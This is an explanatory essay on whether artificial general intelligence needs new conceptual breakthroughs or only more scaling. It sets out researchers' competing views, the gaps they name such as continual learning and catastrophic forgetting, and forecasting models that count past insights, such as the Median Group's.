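# Does artificial general intelligence need several conceptual breakthroughs? The arguments, and the record of hype and plateaus in AI and quantum computing

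## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have pursued that goal since the 1950s. Since about 2012, most progress towards it has come from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called parameters, to reduce error. The best-known products of deep learning are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data or parameters without changing the basic method.

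Researchers disagree about whether scaling and ordinary engineering will lead to AGI or whether AGI needs conceptual breakthroughs. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that lets systems do what existing methods would not, even with more computing power, data or engineering. To those who think many breakthroughs are missing, the present boom often looks like a repeat of earlier ones, which ended in "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest after disappointed expectations. Quantum computing is a comparable field because it has also had large promises and long delays.

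### The range of answers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes close to saying that no new idea is needed. Speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* in early 2026, he restated a hypothesis he first wrote down in 2017, that progress depends heavily on seven factors and little on clever new techniques. Five are computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps giving a useful signal as scale grows. The last two concern numerical stability, which means keeping the numbers inside a large network from growing or shrinking out of control. Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt about the method was about tasks whose results are hard to verify,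 such as writing a novel.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Alex Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that "one or two more big breakthroughs" may be needed. He allowed that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but leaned towards thinking it would not be. Mind Matters' earlier *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quotes him as expecting "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" on top of deep learning. The two remarks alone don't show whether the field made several of those breakthroughs in the meantime or Hassabis came to think that fewer were needed.

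Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, told Project Syndicate that AGI would take a series of advances, each at least as large as deep learning. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said in *Human Level AI* (2022) that scaling was necessary but insufficient, and that some fundamental concepts were missing but nobody knew how many. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he compares the problem to a mountain range in which a climber sees the first mountain but cannot tell whether there are fifty more behind it.

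The strongest version of the claim would be that dozens of ideas are missing. Michael Nielsen, who had earlier worked on quantum computing, came close to it in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his 2015 textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He expected AI to need "many such ideas" but gave no figure. He also repeated a 1980s remark by the mathematician Jack Schwartz that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away", which is better read as a quip than as an estimate.

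Nielsen tried to estimate how much there is to discover. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, which carry two bits of information each, or 250 million bits in total. If half of that concerns the brain, and if the principles peculiar to human thought lie in that half, they fit into 125 million bits, or about 25 million words of English. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can specify only its broad architecture. The calculation limits how long a description of these principles needs to be, but leaves open how many separate ideas it contains. Nielsen found evidence on both sides of that question and thought neither case decisive. When Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that handles hearing, it developed structures much like those of the visual cortex, which hints at a common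 learning principle. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed instead to the brain's hundreds of differently built regions and concluded that intelligence comes from diversity.

These answers differ partly because people define the goal differently. Hassabis requires all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. By that standard, he put AGI five to ten years away. LeCun objects to the term AGI in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) because he regards human intelligence as specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum and lists scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes beyond the human level. People who agree about what current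 systems do can still disagree about how many ideas are missing, because a more demanding definition can require more of them.

### How developers build current systems

A language model begins as a network with random connection strengths. During pretraining, developers feed it text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and have it predict each next token. The number of possible tokens is finite, so the model can assign a probability to each one. Training then adjusts the connection strengths slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some ways of solving problems, since all of these improve its predictions.

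The breadth of the text matters as well as the amount. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from text across the web. When given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which is a rough form of linear regression, although it had not been trained on that exact exercise.

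Further training makes the model useful. It learns to imitate answers written by experts, and it becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that people rated highly. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to make the model better at reaching correct answers through long sequences of intermediate steps. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the result. Amodei said that scores on mathematics contests rise "log-linearly" with this training, meaning that multiplying the amount of training by a fixed factor adds about the same number of points each time. Scores therefore keep rising as long as developers can keep multiplying the amount of training, but each gain of the same size takes more training than the last.

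Developers then surround the finished model with software that lets it search the web, run programs and write notes to itself. LeCun describes some systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. None of this changes the model's connection strengths. The model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Amodei spoke of windows of a million tokens, and he considers models very good at learning within them. Continual learning means lasting learning from new experience after deployment, without full retraining or loss of old skills. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet worked out how to change the model itself in this way.

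Amodei treats reasoning training as one more objective to scale, but another observer could call the move from predicting text to rewarding correct reasoning a new idea. How many ideas the field has had, and how many it still lacks, depends on whether changes like this one count as new ideas.

### Why people disagree about what counts: the transformer

In *Strong AI isn't here yet*, Constantin (2017) counts neural networks and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error, as major advances. She counts particular network designs, such as the convolutional networks that transformed image recognition, as minor ones.

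A few months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, a new network design that became the basis of today's large language models. Earlier recurrent networks read text one word at a time and kept a running summary. Information from much earlier in the text tended to fade, and processing the words in sequence made training slow. A transformer instead compares the tokens in a passage with one another and updates each using information from those most relevant to it, a step called self-attention. During training it processes the whole passage in parallel, which suits modern chips.

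By Constantin's standard, the transformer was a minor advance. Attention mechanisms already existed (LeCun credits Yoshua Bengio's laboratory with getting them noticed around 2015), and transformers learn by backpropagation like the networks before them. More than a year after the transformer appeared, Lee still said that AI had had only one breakthrough, deep learning, and that the rest was application (Quartz, *AI has had just one breakthrough, says Kai-Fu Lee*). Yet LeCun also recalls that many researchers suspected recurrent networks would not go very far. If they were right, extra computing power would not have turned those networks into today's models, and the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough. The answer depends on how well recurrent networks would have done with the investment that went to transformers.

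Smaller advances raise the same difficulty. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the trick of dividing a network's random starting values by a constant so that later layers do not produce values that are too large. The page ranks this among the primary ideas behind deep learning. In Amodei's list, this kind of trick would fall under numerical stability, which is a condition for scaling rather than an alternative to it.

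How large an idea must be to count as a breakthrough matters most when someone argues from a count. Lee's two statements, that AI has had one breakthrough in about seventy years and that a series of equally large ones is still to come, together make the outlook seem bleak. Counting smaller ideas would add many past breakthroughs and shorten the gaps between them, but it would also add to the number still to find. An argument that counts only the largest past ideas but includes small future ones will overstate the wait.

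### What an "AI winter" would and would not mean

People who talk about a coming AI winter conflate three events that can each happen without the others: investors withdraw their money, capability levels off, or researchers show that a method cannot reach the goal.

Investors in AI can lose money even if the technology keeps working. Hassabis thinks parts of the industry are probably in a bubble, citing multibillion-dollar funding rounds for companies with basically no product or research. Kantrowitz described a scenario to him in which new training runs bring limited returns, small models make AI as cheap as web search, and enormous commitments to data centres lose their value. Hassabis called this plausible but unlikely. In that scenario, investors would lose heavily, but users would still have systems as capable as before, at lower prices.

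A plateau is a period in which measured capability stops improving or improves much more slowly. Investors may stay through a plateau, because companies could keep earning from abilities that customers have not yet put to use, and Hassabis believes there are many of these. A plateau also does not prove that the method has reached its limit, since a shortage of data or chips can slow progress even when the method is sound. Some observers had feared that developers would run out of training data, but Hassabis replied that existing designs and data could still produce further gains.

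LeCun makes a different criticism of language models. He argues that they lack a proper world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. Even if he is right that they cannot reach human-level intelligence without one, they could still improve every year at programming and mathematics, and their makers could still grow rich. Neither rising scores on such tasks nor a stock-market crash would therefore show whether he is right. The past AI winters were, by definition, withdrawals of money and interest, so each needs separate evidence to show whether capability had also stalled or the methods of the day had failed in principle.

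### The argument in steps

The case for a distant AGI combines several claims:

1. Current methods lack certain abilities that AGI requires.
2. Each missing ability needs a new idea.
3. New ideas arrive slowly and unpredictably.
4. Past enthusiasts misjudged how many ideas were missing and how long they would take, and present enthusiasts are probably doing the same.
5. AGI is therefore probably far off.

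Tests of current systems and arguments about how those systems work are both evidence about whether abilities are missing, but both become outdated. In 2016 LeCun wrote, in O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*, that significant progress would require breakthroughs in predictive learning, reasoning, attention and episodic memory. Predictive learning and attention have since become the foundation of language models.

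A gap might close without a new idea. Constantin argued in 2017 that researchers would probably have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to learn them, and compared the alternative to finding a cure for cancer by accident in a mass of biological data. GPT-2's rough ability to do regression is slight evidence against this, since it came from broader training text and not from a theory of regression built into the network. The most useful evidence is a record of how earlier gaps closed, although it cannot guarantee that the rest will close. Amodei concedes that it is puzzling that models need trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime. He guesses that this does not matter, because pretraining does part of what evolution did for people.

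The evidence on the pace of discovery comes from the history of past ideas and the productivity of research. The trick with starting values came six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That figure measures effort, not time, so a field can keep up its pace if it adds researchers fast enough. AI systems may add to the research workforce. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that running more agents in parallel brings steeply diminishing gains on harder problems, and leaves open whether agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs.

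The history of AI's booms, the record of expert forecasts and the comparison with quantum computing are evidence about forecasters, so they bear on the charge of misjudgement. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one, and people can reasonably choose different sets.

Someone who accepts all of this still has to estimate how many ideas are missing and how quickly they will be found before concluding that AGI is far off. Suppose six ideas are missing and each takes five years to find on average. If work on each can begin only after the previous one is found, the total averages 30 years. If separate teams look for all six at once, and the chance of finding each idea stays constant from year to year, the average wait for the last one is 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or about 12 years. Nobody knows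 the real figures, or how far the missing ideas depend on one another. LeCun's own conclusion in 2022 was more modest than the fifth claim. He argued that nobody can predict how long human-level AI will take, because the number of missing concepts is unknown.

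## Arguments from what current systems lack

The most direct way to argue that breakthroughs are missing is to name something that people can do and current systems cannot, then explain why more scale would not supply it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, listed such gaps in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), three years before ChatGPT. Hassabis gave his most recent list in April 2026 in an interview at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). LeCun's list appears in The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, and R&D World reports one from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, explained his view to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road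 to AGI* (2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeared the same month.

| Person | Abilities named as missing |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Language with common sense; building new concepts and theories on earlier ones; inventing high-level actions for long plans; deciding what is worth thinking about |
| Demis Hassabis | Continual learning; selective memory; long-term reasoning and planning; consistency; world models; inventing hypotheses |
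| Yann LeCun | Understanding of the physical world; permanent memory; reasoning; hierarchical planning |
| Gary Marcus | Dependable performance outside the training data; distinct parts for distinct mental functions |
| Ilya Sutskever | Generalising as well as people do, from as little experience |
| Yarrow Bouchard | Hierarchical planning; continual learning; learning from video; data efficiency; generalisation; reliability |

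The lists overlap a good deal. Their authors disagree more about what it would take to fill the gaps.

### Why more scale might not help

Marcus's reason goes back to *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When he then gave them odd numbers, they tended to copy every digit except the last, which they still gave as 0. They failed because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it, and the connections from the last digit had carried only 0s, so they never changed. Those connections would have changed only if he had included odd numbers in the training, no matter how many even numbers he used.

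Marcus concludes that such networks fail outside their training data and that AI needs hybrid systems with different parts for different jobs. A supporter of scaling can conclude from the same experiment that developers should broaden the data until little lies outside it. The two views differ in their predictions only for problems unlike anything in the training data. Marcus maintains his position in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, where he writes that he always expected scaling to fall short of AGI, and that it has.

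Sutskever sees a similar weakness in much larger models. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years.

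Bouchard's evidence for the same gap is older. AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top human league. But AlphaStar began with no knowledge of anything else, whereas a language model starts a new task after learning from a large part of the written record. Bouchard also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. One reader objected that o3, an OpenAI model, had done about as well as people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each give only a few examples of a rule. Bouchard replied that deep learning had long shown a tiny ability to generalise and still had only that. He therefore accepts that the ability exists, but its size remains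 in dispute.

LeCun has argued that language models would be unreliable at any scale because they write one token at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a thousand-token answer with an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. The second assumption no longer holds in general, because models trained to reason do correct themselves, though unevenly. Hassabis described playing chess against Google's Gemini, which sometimes recognises that a move is a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays it anyway. He thought that "one or two tweaks" might be enough to fix such gaps.

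The argument about video concerns the training method. A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but not to every possible next frame of a video, because there are far too many. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of what comes next instead of the pixels. His former colleagues at Meta built V-JEPA 2 (2025) on this principle. After training on more than a million hours of video and fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. Bouchard counts this as possible progress but wants independent experts to confirm Meta's account.

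Hassabis doubts that the older approach has failed. In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he described Google's video generator, Veo, as a kind of model of the physical world, because it has to capture how liquids and objects behave to make a convincing scene. He conceded that its physics was not accurate. A scene can look realistic to people without being accurate enough for a robot to plan with, so realistic video is weak evidence on LeCun's point.

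Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. In Bouchard's example, making a sandwich includes getting some bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which includes stepping over the cat. Russell thought a machine should invent the middle levels itself, because nobody can plan a week as a sequence of muscle movements. Language models have an advantage here that he could not have seen tested in 2019, because people have already named most useful middle-level actions and described how to carry them out. A model would still have to invent middle-level actions for work that nobody has described.

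Russell's general objection to relying on computing power was that a faster computer running the wrong program only reaches the wrong answer sooner. In March 2025 he told *New Scientist* that the benefits of conventional scaling had visibly levelled off about a year earlier.

### What Hassabis and Altman said in 2026

At Y Combinator, Garry Tan, who runs the firm, asked Hassabis how much of the final design for AGI already existed. Hassabis said he was pretty sure that pretraining, learning from human ratings and step-by-step reasoning would all be part of it. He then put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at "about 50-50". The alternative he described was that existing techniques would get there "with some incremental innovation". On that description, the chance that scaling is enough without any new ideas, even small ones, is below one half, though people have taken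 his answer to mean even odds.

Hassabis's estimates show no clear trend. At Davos in January 2026, he leaned towards one or two breakthroughs when speaking to Kantrowitz. He also told Bloomberg there that the odds of transformers being enough by themselves were 50/50, and that "a small handful, less than five" breakthroughs might remain, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

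Demis Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI much more than his list of what current systems lack. Bouchard's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (2025) quotes him in January 2025 saying that AGI was three to five years away and that reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the invention of hypotheses were missing. A year later he gave much the same list but said five to ten years. By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Mint carried as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He had by then given up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could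 arrive by 2028* attributes part of his confidence to progress with agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Bouchard thinks the list is incompatible with the dates. Researchers have worked on all of these problems for decades, and papers on hierarchical planning by reinforcement learning date back to the early 1990s. Bouchard suggests asking forecasters about each problem separately. That would expose hidden assumptions, but adding up the answers would overstate the wait if one idea solved several problems. Hassabis names about six missing abilities and at most a few missing ideas, so he must think that some ideas will provide more than one ability or that some abilities need no big idea.

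On 14 February 2026, someone at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford, asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman which undervalued area of AI now resembled OpenAI in 2016. Altman bet that researchers would find a new architecture as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it. He added that models were now good enough to help with the search. His remark circulated widely in March after Marcus wrote about it, and critics have treated it as a change of mind.

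Marcus reads this as a concession that AGI needs a major breakthrough, but Altman did not say that. In the same talk he told students that those in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). The remark shows that Altman expects a better architecture than the transformer, but he could also believe that the transformer will reach AGI first. Marcus contrasts the remark with Altman's claim, about a year earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but the two statements are compatible.

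### Continual learning in detail

Continual learning is the most useful example because Hassabis and Bouchard both name it and researchers understand its main obstacle well. When developers train a finished network on new material, each step changes the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce the error on that material, without protecting what the network learned before.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results. Suppose it has learned *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1, which correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Now it has to learn that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is 0, so training changes only *w*₁, raising it to 3. The old inputs now give 4 instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, so the model had enough capacity, but the new example contained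 no information about what the old one required.

Large networks have the same difficulty across billions of weights, most of which contribute to many skills. A small training step of size η on new material changes the error on old material by roughly −η(*g*₁ · *g*₂), where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the error on the old and new material. Each gradient points in the direction in which its error rises fastest. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, and learning the new material increases the error on the old. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

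The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the small model, alternating between the two examples leads to the weights 3 and −1. Hassabis, whose doctoral research was on the brain's memory system, pointed out that the brain seems to do something similar in sleep. He also noted that DeepMind used replay in 2013 in a program that learned to play Atari games. Developers of language models use it on a large scale whenever they train a new model on old and new data together. This works but is far too slow and expensive to do after every working day.

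More recent methods try to limit forgetting without repeating all the earlier training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots that each new fact activated unusually strongly. Ordinary training on the new facts cut the model's score on an established set of questions by 89%, and a popular method that trains a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their method cut it by 11% while teaching the new facts equally well.

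Another group of methods limits how far training shifts the model's behaviour. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples written by others, even when both teach the new task equally well. In reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it already tends to give, so its behaviour changes less. Shenfeld, Agrawal and two co-authors extended the idea to tasks without a reward in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They put an expert's demonstration in the model's context window, then trained the same model to behave that way without the demonstration. A single model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

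Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google took a more radical approach in *Nested Learning* (2025). They built a model whose parts update at different speeds, so some follow recent events while others hold more lasting knowledge.

All of these methods reduce forgetting in experiments with sets of facts or short series of skills. An employee who learns a job over a year also has to decide which events matter, draw the right lesson from a single mistake and ignore bad information. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero could keep improving on what it already knew. But it was playing a game in which every match ends with a clear result, and he said it remained to be seen whether such techniques would carry over to the real world.

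Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and put everything the model needs into its context window. Hassabis and Tan called this "duct tape". Hassabis estimated that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of someone's waking hours would take about 1.4 billion tokens, and the model would still have to find the relevant moment among them. The same window holds a much longer stretch of office work done in text. Amodei told Patel that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and learning within the context window could be enough. If he is right about most office work, a system could do that work without continual learning, though it might still fail as a companion or a household robot.

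### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against relying on human insight in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into AI systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that used growing computing power then overtook these systems. Massive search won in chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed edge detectors. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods, chiefly search and learning, and let the system discover the rest.

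Sutton has become a critic of language models, though his essay *The Bitter Lesson* is often cited in their defence. In 2025 he told Patel that they learn to imitate what people say, without a goal or any way to find out from experience whether they were right. The Decoder reports that he and David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, have called for systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human knowledge. He also wrote to Marcus to praise Marcus's long campaign on the limits of language models. R&D World describes this as a reversal, which is only partly fair. The essay warned against filling systems with what people have already discovered, and training a model on human text arguably does that. Sutton also didn't claim that AI needs no new ideas. Learning from self-play was once new, and the essay is about which kinds of ideas will last.

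The scaling hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that existing general methods will yield general intelligence if developers make them big enough. Its main evidence is scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text follows a power law, falling as training compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The pattern held over many orders of magnitude.

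The law covers only the error in predicting text, so the hypothesis needs a further step from better prediction to broader ability. Sutskever used to illustrate this step with a detective novel: to predict the name that follows "the murderer is", a model has to have followed the plot. Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the same point when he says that deep learning captures the process that produced the data and not just the data. Marcus replies that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law on the density of chips, and can stop holding. Both points are sound, and they leave the question open. Predicting text requires a model to learn a great deal about the world, but no law guarantees that it will learn everything AGI requires at a scale anyone can afford.

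Amodei's version of the hypothesis is broader, covering training models to reason as well as to predict text, and he regards it as much the same as Sutton's lesson. That breadth protects it from some objections but also makes it hard to refute, because Amodei could count even a new training objective that produced continual learning as one more thing to scale.

Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defends current models by comparing text prediction with evolution, a simple rule that produced great complexity through enormous scale. The comparison shows that a simple rule can be enough, but not that text prediction is enough or that the required scale is achievable.

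In April 2026 Brockman said that GPT-type models were "going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI was "70-80% there", in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and defined it as a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven abilities. Hassabis's definition is broader and includes physical skill and the highest human creativity. Brockman also said that where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than of science, and admitted that OpenAI was making a bet by concentrating on these models and closing its video generator, Sora.

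His percentage has no unit, so it gives little indication of how much time or how many ideas the rest will take. The last part of a task can be the hardest. Sutskever, quoted by Bouchard, warned in 2023 that his Tesla seemed able to do everything but was still a long way from being reliable. Moving from 90% to 99% reliability and then to 99.9% means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors each time. Similarly, Hassabis said in January that an agent that can do 95% of a task still needs supervision, so a person cannot simply hand the task over.

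### When a missing ability needs no new idea

The argument from missing abilities works only if each ability requires a new idea, and several have arrived without one. Russell's first item, language with common sense, is the clearest example. When he published his book in October 2019, the transformer was two years old and OpenAI had already released GPT-2. Most of the improvement in how machines handle language since then has come from enlarging and refining methods that existed when he wrote. LeCun could object that common sense about the physical world is still missing, and Marcus that models still make absurd mistakes, so the gap has not closed completely. But anyone who concluded in 2019 that machines would need another conceptual breakthrough to converse fluently on nearly any subject would have been wrong.

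In a smaller example, Brockman said he had tested models for years by asking them to build the same website. During 2025 it took about four hours and many prompts to get it right, and by December one prompt was enough. He mainly credited better pretraining. An executive's anecdote about his own product is weak evidence of how large the improvement was, but it illustrates an ability improving gradually without a change in the underlying principle.

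The software around a model, which Brockman calls the "harness", can also supply what the model lacks. Hassabis suggested that developers might improve reasoning by monitoring a model's chain of thought and interrupting it midway. He sees the limits of this approach most clearly in agents, which he said are useful for parts of tasks but don't adapt well to the particular setting in which people use them. He regards continual learning as the missing capability.

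Sometimes the idea already exists, but researchers have yet to apply it at scale. Hassabis sees the reasoning modes of today's models as a return to methods that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. He said his researchers were going back to other ideas from that period, including a form of search that explores many possible sequences of moves. Someone listing the missing ideas in 2020 might well have included one for reasoning, even though much of the answer had already been published.

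An ability may also prove unnecessary, depending on the definition of AGI. A system that only has to work on a computer may not need to learn from video, while one that has to match people at physical tasks probably does. The need for data efficiency depends on the task. AlphaStar learned very inefficiently but still reached the top league, because simulated games are easy to run in large numbers. Developers can do the same wherever they can simulate a task or check the answers by computer, but they cannot collect 60,000 years of experience with drug trials or company takeovers.

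A better argument would therefore identify the mechanism behind a failure and show that scaling doesn't remove it. Marcus's experiment with even numbers and the analysis of forgetting both do this, but each rules out only one remedy. Training on more even numbers doesn't help, but training on odd ones does. Further training on new data causes forgetting, but replaying old data prevents it. LeCun's case against predicting pixels is limited in the same way. It gives a reason to expect one method of learning from video to be wasteful, but leaves open whether a language model with good tools needs to learn from video at all.

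### Why closed gaps do not prove that the rest will close

Supporters of scaling often point to a long line of failed objections. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Brockman recalled critics who accepted that deep learning worked for computer vision but said it would never work for machine translation. It produced great results there in 2014, and he said the pattern repeated in one subfield after another. Altman tells a similar story about researchers who expected existing approaches to level off.

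Even a perfect record of closing gaps leaves considerable doubt about whether all the remaining ones will close. Suppose that all ten earlier gaps have closed, that six others remain, and that before any results were seen, every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next gap closes. The probability that all six close is (10 + 1)/(10 + 6 + 1), or about 65%. The rule also assumes that the remaining gaps resemble the closed ones, and there is good reason to think they don't.

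Developers have made the fastest progress where data is plentiful or a computer can check the answers. Brockman said that OpenAI had found it much harder to teach a model what makes a good poem, but he expects models to help by grading such work against written criteria. If that works, developers will be able to use known methods to train models on many more tasks. If the graders reward answers that merely look good, progress in mathematics, where computers can check answers, will have been a poor guide to progress on these other tasks. Continual learning is one of the harder cases, because it may take months to find out whether something learned on the job was worth learning.

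Bouchard rejects extrapolating from recent progress to AGI, or from minimal progress on the six problems to centuries of waiting. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Bouchard argues that neither projection means much without an explanation of what is driving the trend. Bouchard still calls AGI very unlikely within five to ten years, and considers any guess beyond that futile. That forecast rests largely on the claim that there has been minimal progress on the six problems, which is the most disputed part of the essay.

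The lists can also grow. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now says that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Brockman said much the same about how he would have judged today's systems five years ago. Both men build the models, so it is not only sceptics, whom critics sometimes accuse of moving the goalposts, who have revised their standards. The two men found out what their earlier idea of AGI had left out only once they had systems that met it.

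## Counting the ideas that AI progress has needed

A list of missing abilities does not show how many ideas are missing, so some forecasters have started from the ideas researchers have already found. They estimate what share of the ideas needed these make up, then work out how long the rest will take to find.

### The Median Group's insights model

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, built a forecasting model on this principle. Its members listed major technical insights in the history of AI and recorded who discovered each one. They defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that makes systems more capable without using more resources. They left out computing power because they thought it could not keep AI advancing by itself.

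The model counts discoveries that its makers judged at least as significant as the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. They fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945, which assumes that important ideas arrive at a steady rate. Getting a date from the line also requires the share of the ideas needed for AGI that researchers have already found. Nobody knows that share, so the model uses a range of possible values with a probability for each. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose a Pareto distribution, which gives a lot of weight to the possibility that the ideas found so far are a tiny part of the total.

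A simplified version shows how much the date of the last idea depends on the share already found. Suppose researchers started with none of the ideas in 1945 and find them at a steady rate. If they had found a share *s* of the total by 2018, 73 years later, they will find the last one in the year 1945 + 73/*s*.

| Share found by 2018 | Year of the last idea |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2026 |
| 80% | 2036 |
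| 50% | 2091 |
| 25% | 2237 |
| 10% | 2675 |
| 5% | 3405 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reports that the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. The simplified version comes within about one percentage point of these figures if the chance that *s* is below *x* equals *x* to the power 0.23. This distribution gives a 50% chance that researchers had found less than about 5% of the ideas by 2018, and a 15% chance that they had found more than half.

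Someone could just as reasonably treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 then rises from 8% to 30%, and the median date moves from after 3000 to 2091. Both forecasts use the same list of past discoveries and the same rate of discovery, so the result depends much more on the guess about the share than on the history of AI.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Epoch AI points out that it is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest ideas first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The model also provides no evidence on whether AGI needs new ideas at all, because its makers assumed that it does.

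### How the insights model compares with others

Epoch AI's figures come from a literature review it compiled around the time of ChatGPT's release. The review covers five models for forecasting when general or "transformative" AI will arrive, and Epoch AI's staff weighted each by how much they trusted it.

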